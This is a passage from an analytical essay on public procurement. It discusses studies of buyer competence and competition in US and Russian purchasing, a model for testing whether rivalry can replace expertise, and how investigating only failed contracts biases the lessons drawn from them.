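In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) study the buyers in US federal procurement. They measured each office's competence using a survey in which federal employees described their own workplaces, and combined this measure with records of federal contracts for services and construction.

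Agencies may give their most difficult contracts to their best people, so a simple comparison of offices could make competent ones look worse at avoiding delays than they are. Decarolis and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competence that followed the deaths of certain employees, because a death can weaken an office for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts.

More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. The researchers calculated that if every federal office were as competent as NASA, which ranked in roughly the top tenth, delays on the contracts in their data would fall by a total of 4.8 million days and cost overruns by $6.7 billion. Those totals depend on extending the effect of a few deaths to large improvements across the whole government.

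Cooperation within the office seemed to matter most, which fits the British and Australian cases, where the buyers' staff knew something important but did not pass it on. On the West Coast franchise, lawyers had a concern that never reached the people making the decision. In Queensland, one accountant had seen the earlier prices and another judged the later ones.

In Russia, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) measured how much prices depend on who does the buying, in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*. They used 16 million public purchases and compared the prices that different buyers paid for very similar items. Their approach can be written in simplified form as

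log price = item + official + organisation + everything else.

Some officials bought for several organisations, and some organisations used several officials. If prices fall wherever a particular official takes over, the official is probably the cause. If prices stay high at one hospital no matter who does the buying, the cause is probably the hospital.

Purchasing officials and their organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices for the same kind of item. Buyers who paid less also bought higher-quality goods. Most of the purchases were of goods that many firms could supply, and the state bought many of them through open auctions. If competition alone had set prices, they would have varied little with who ran the auction.

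A competent buyer may get lower prices partly by attracting more bidders, for example by writing clear requirements and paying on time. Competence would then lower prices by increasing competition, and it would make little sense to attribute the lower prices to one rather than the other.

### What a direct test would measure

None of these studies tests whether rivalry can replace expertise. To do that, researchers would have to compare the benefit of rivalry for skilled buyers with its benefit for unskilled ones. Let *Y* be the share of good decisions, let *R* be 1 if there are rivals and 0 if there is one supplier, and let *E* be 1 for an expert buyer and 0 for a novice. Then

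*Y* = *a* + *bR* + *cE* + *dRE*.

Rivalry adds *b* for a novice and *b* + *d* for an expert, so whether it substitutes for expertise or presupposes it depends on *d*, the difference between the two gains. In the invented percentages used earlier, if rivalry substitutes for expertise, it adds 28 points for a novice and 10 for an expert (*b* = 28, *d* = −18). If it presupposes expertise, it adds nothing for a novice and 10 points for an expert (*b* = 0, *d* = 10).

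The defence study estimates the average effect of more rivalry across all kinds of buyer. The other two studies estimate the average effect of buyer competence across purchases with many bidders and with few. These averages are not enough to calculate *d*, and no published study appears to have measured it for public procurement.

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi come closest to testing whether the effect of competition depends on the buyer's competence. They found that a policy of favouring domestic suppliers in Russian auctions had different effects depending on how effective the buyer was. But the policy favours some bidders within a competition, so its effects do not measure the difference between holding a competition and not holding one.

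American data might allow a better test. Researchers could repeat the comparison at the $25,000 threshold separately for defence offices with high and low competence scores. If advertising did the most harm in low-scoring offices, that would suggest a buyer needs expertise to benefit from additional bidders. If low-scoring offices gained more than high-scoring ones, competition would be making up for some of their lack of expertise.

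Even that test would be about rival offers rather than rival arguments, and late delivery is only a rough sign that the buyer picked the wrong firm. An experiment on AI debate can vary the judge and the number of experts at the same time, and it can use questions with known answers.

### Which competitions leave a record

Queensland's inquiry held 36 days of public hearings and examined 60 witnesses, according to Newman. Earlier reviews had studied the payroll failure, but Chesterman was the first to examine how the state had chosen IBM. If the system had paid people correctly, probably no one would have discovered the discarded scores or the missing price comparison. Other governments may have chosen suppliers just as carelessly and escaped scrutiny because the systems they bought happened to work.

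Investigating only failures can make warnings look more reliable than they are. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 competitions, a losing bidder warns in 200 of them that the winner's price is too low.

| | Projects that succeed | Projects that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rival warned about the price | 180 | 20 |
| No warning | 780 | 20 |

Of the 200 warnings, 180 were false alarms. Inquiries into the 40 failures would find an ignored warning in half of them, so readers might wrongly conclude that buyers should always heed warnings. A warning raises the risk of failure from 2.5% to 10%, which is enough to justify asking the low bidder hard questions but not rejecting the bid. A buyer who always rejected such bids would have turned down SpaceX just because its price was low.

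Documented cases can also be biased in the opposite direction, because they overrepresent rivals who spoke up. The West Coast error and NASA's waiver are on record because a losing company had the money and the motive to bring a case. When all the rivals miss a flaw, or all prefer to keep quiet about it, nobody brings a case, and investigators can later only guess what the bidders knew, as with the F-35.

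After the West Coast competition collapsed, reviewers from other British government departments examined how the transport department was handling some purchases that had not failed, including trains and search-and-rescue helicopters. The National Audit Office reports that they found the controls broadly in line with common public-sector practice. This suggests that the franchise was not typical of the department's work, although common practice may itself be poor, and a quick review of procedures might not have found an inflation error either.

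The three statistical studies largely avoid the problem because they include ordinary contracts that nobody investigated. But those contracts are mostly small or routine. A government may buy only one lunar lander or statewide payroll system in a generation, and the record of such purchases consists mainly of those that went wrong or ended in court.
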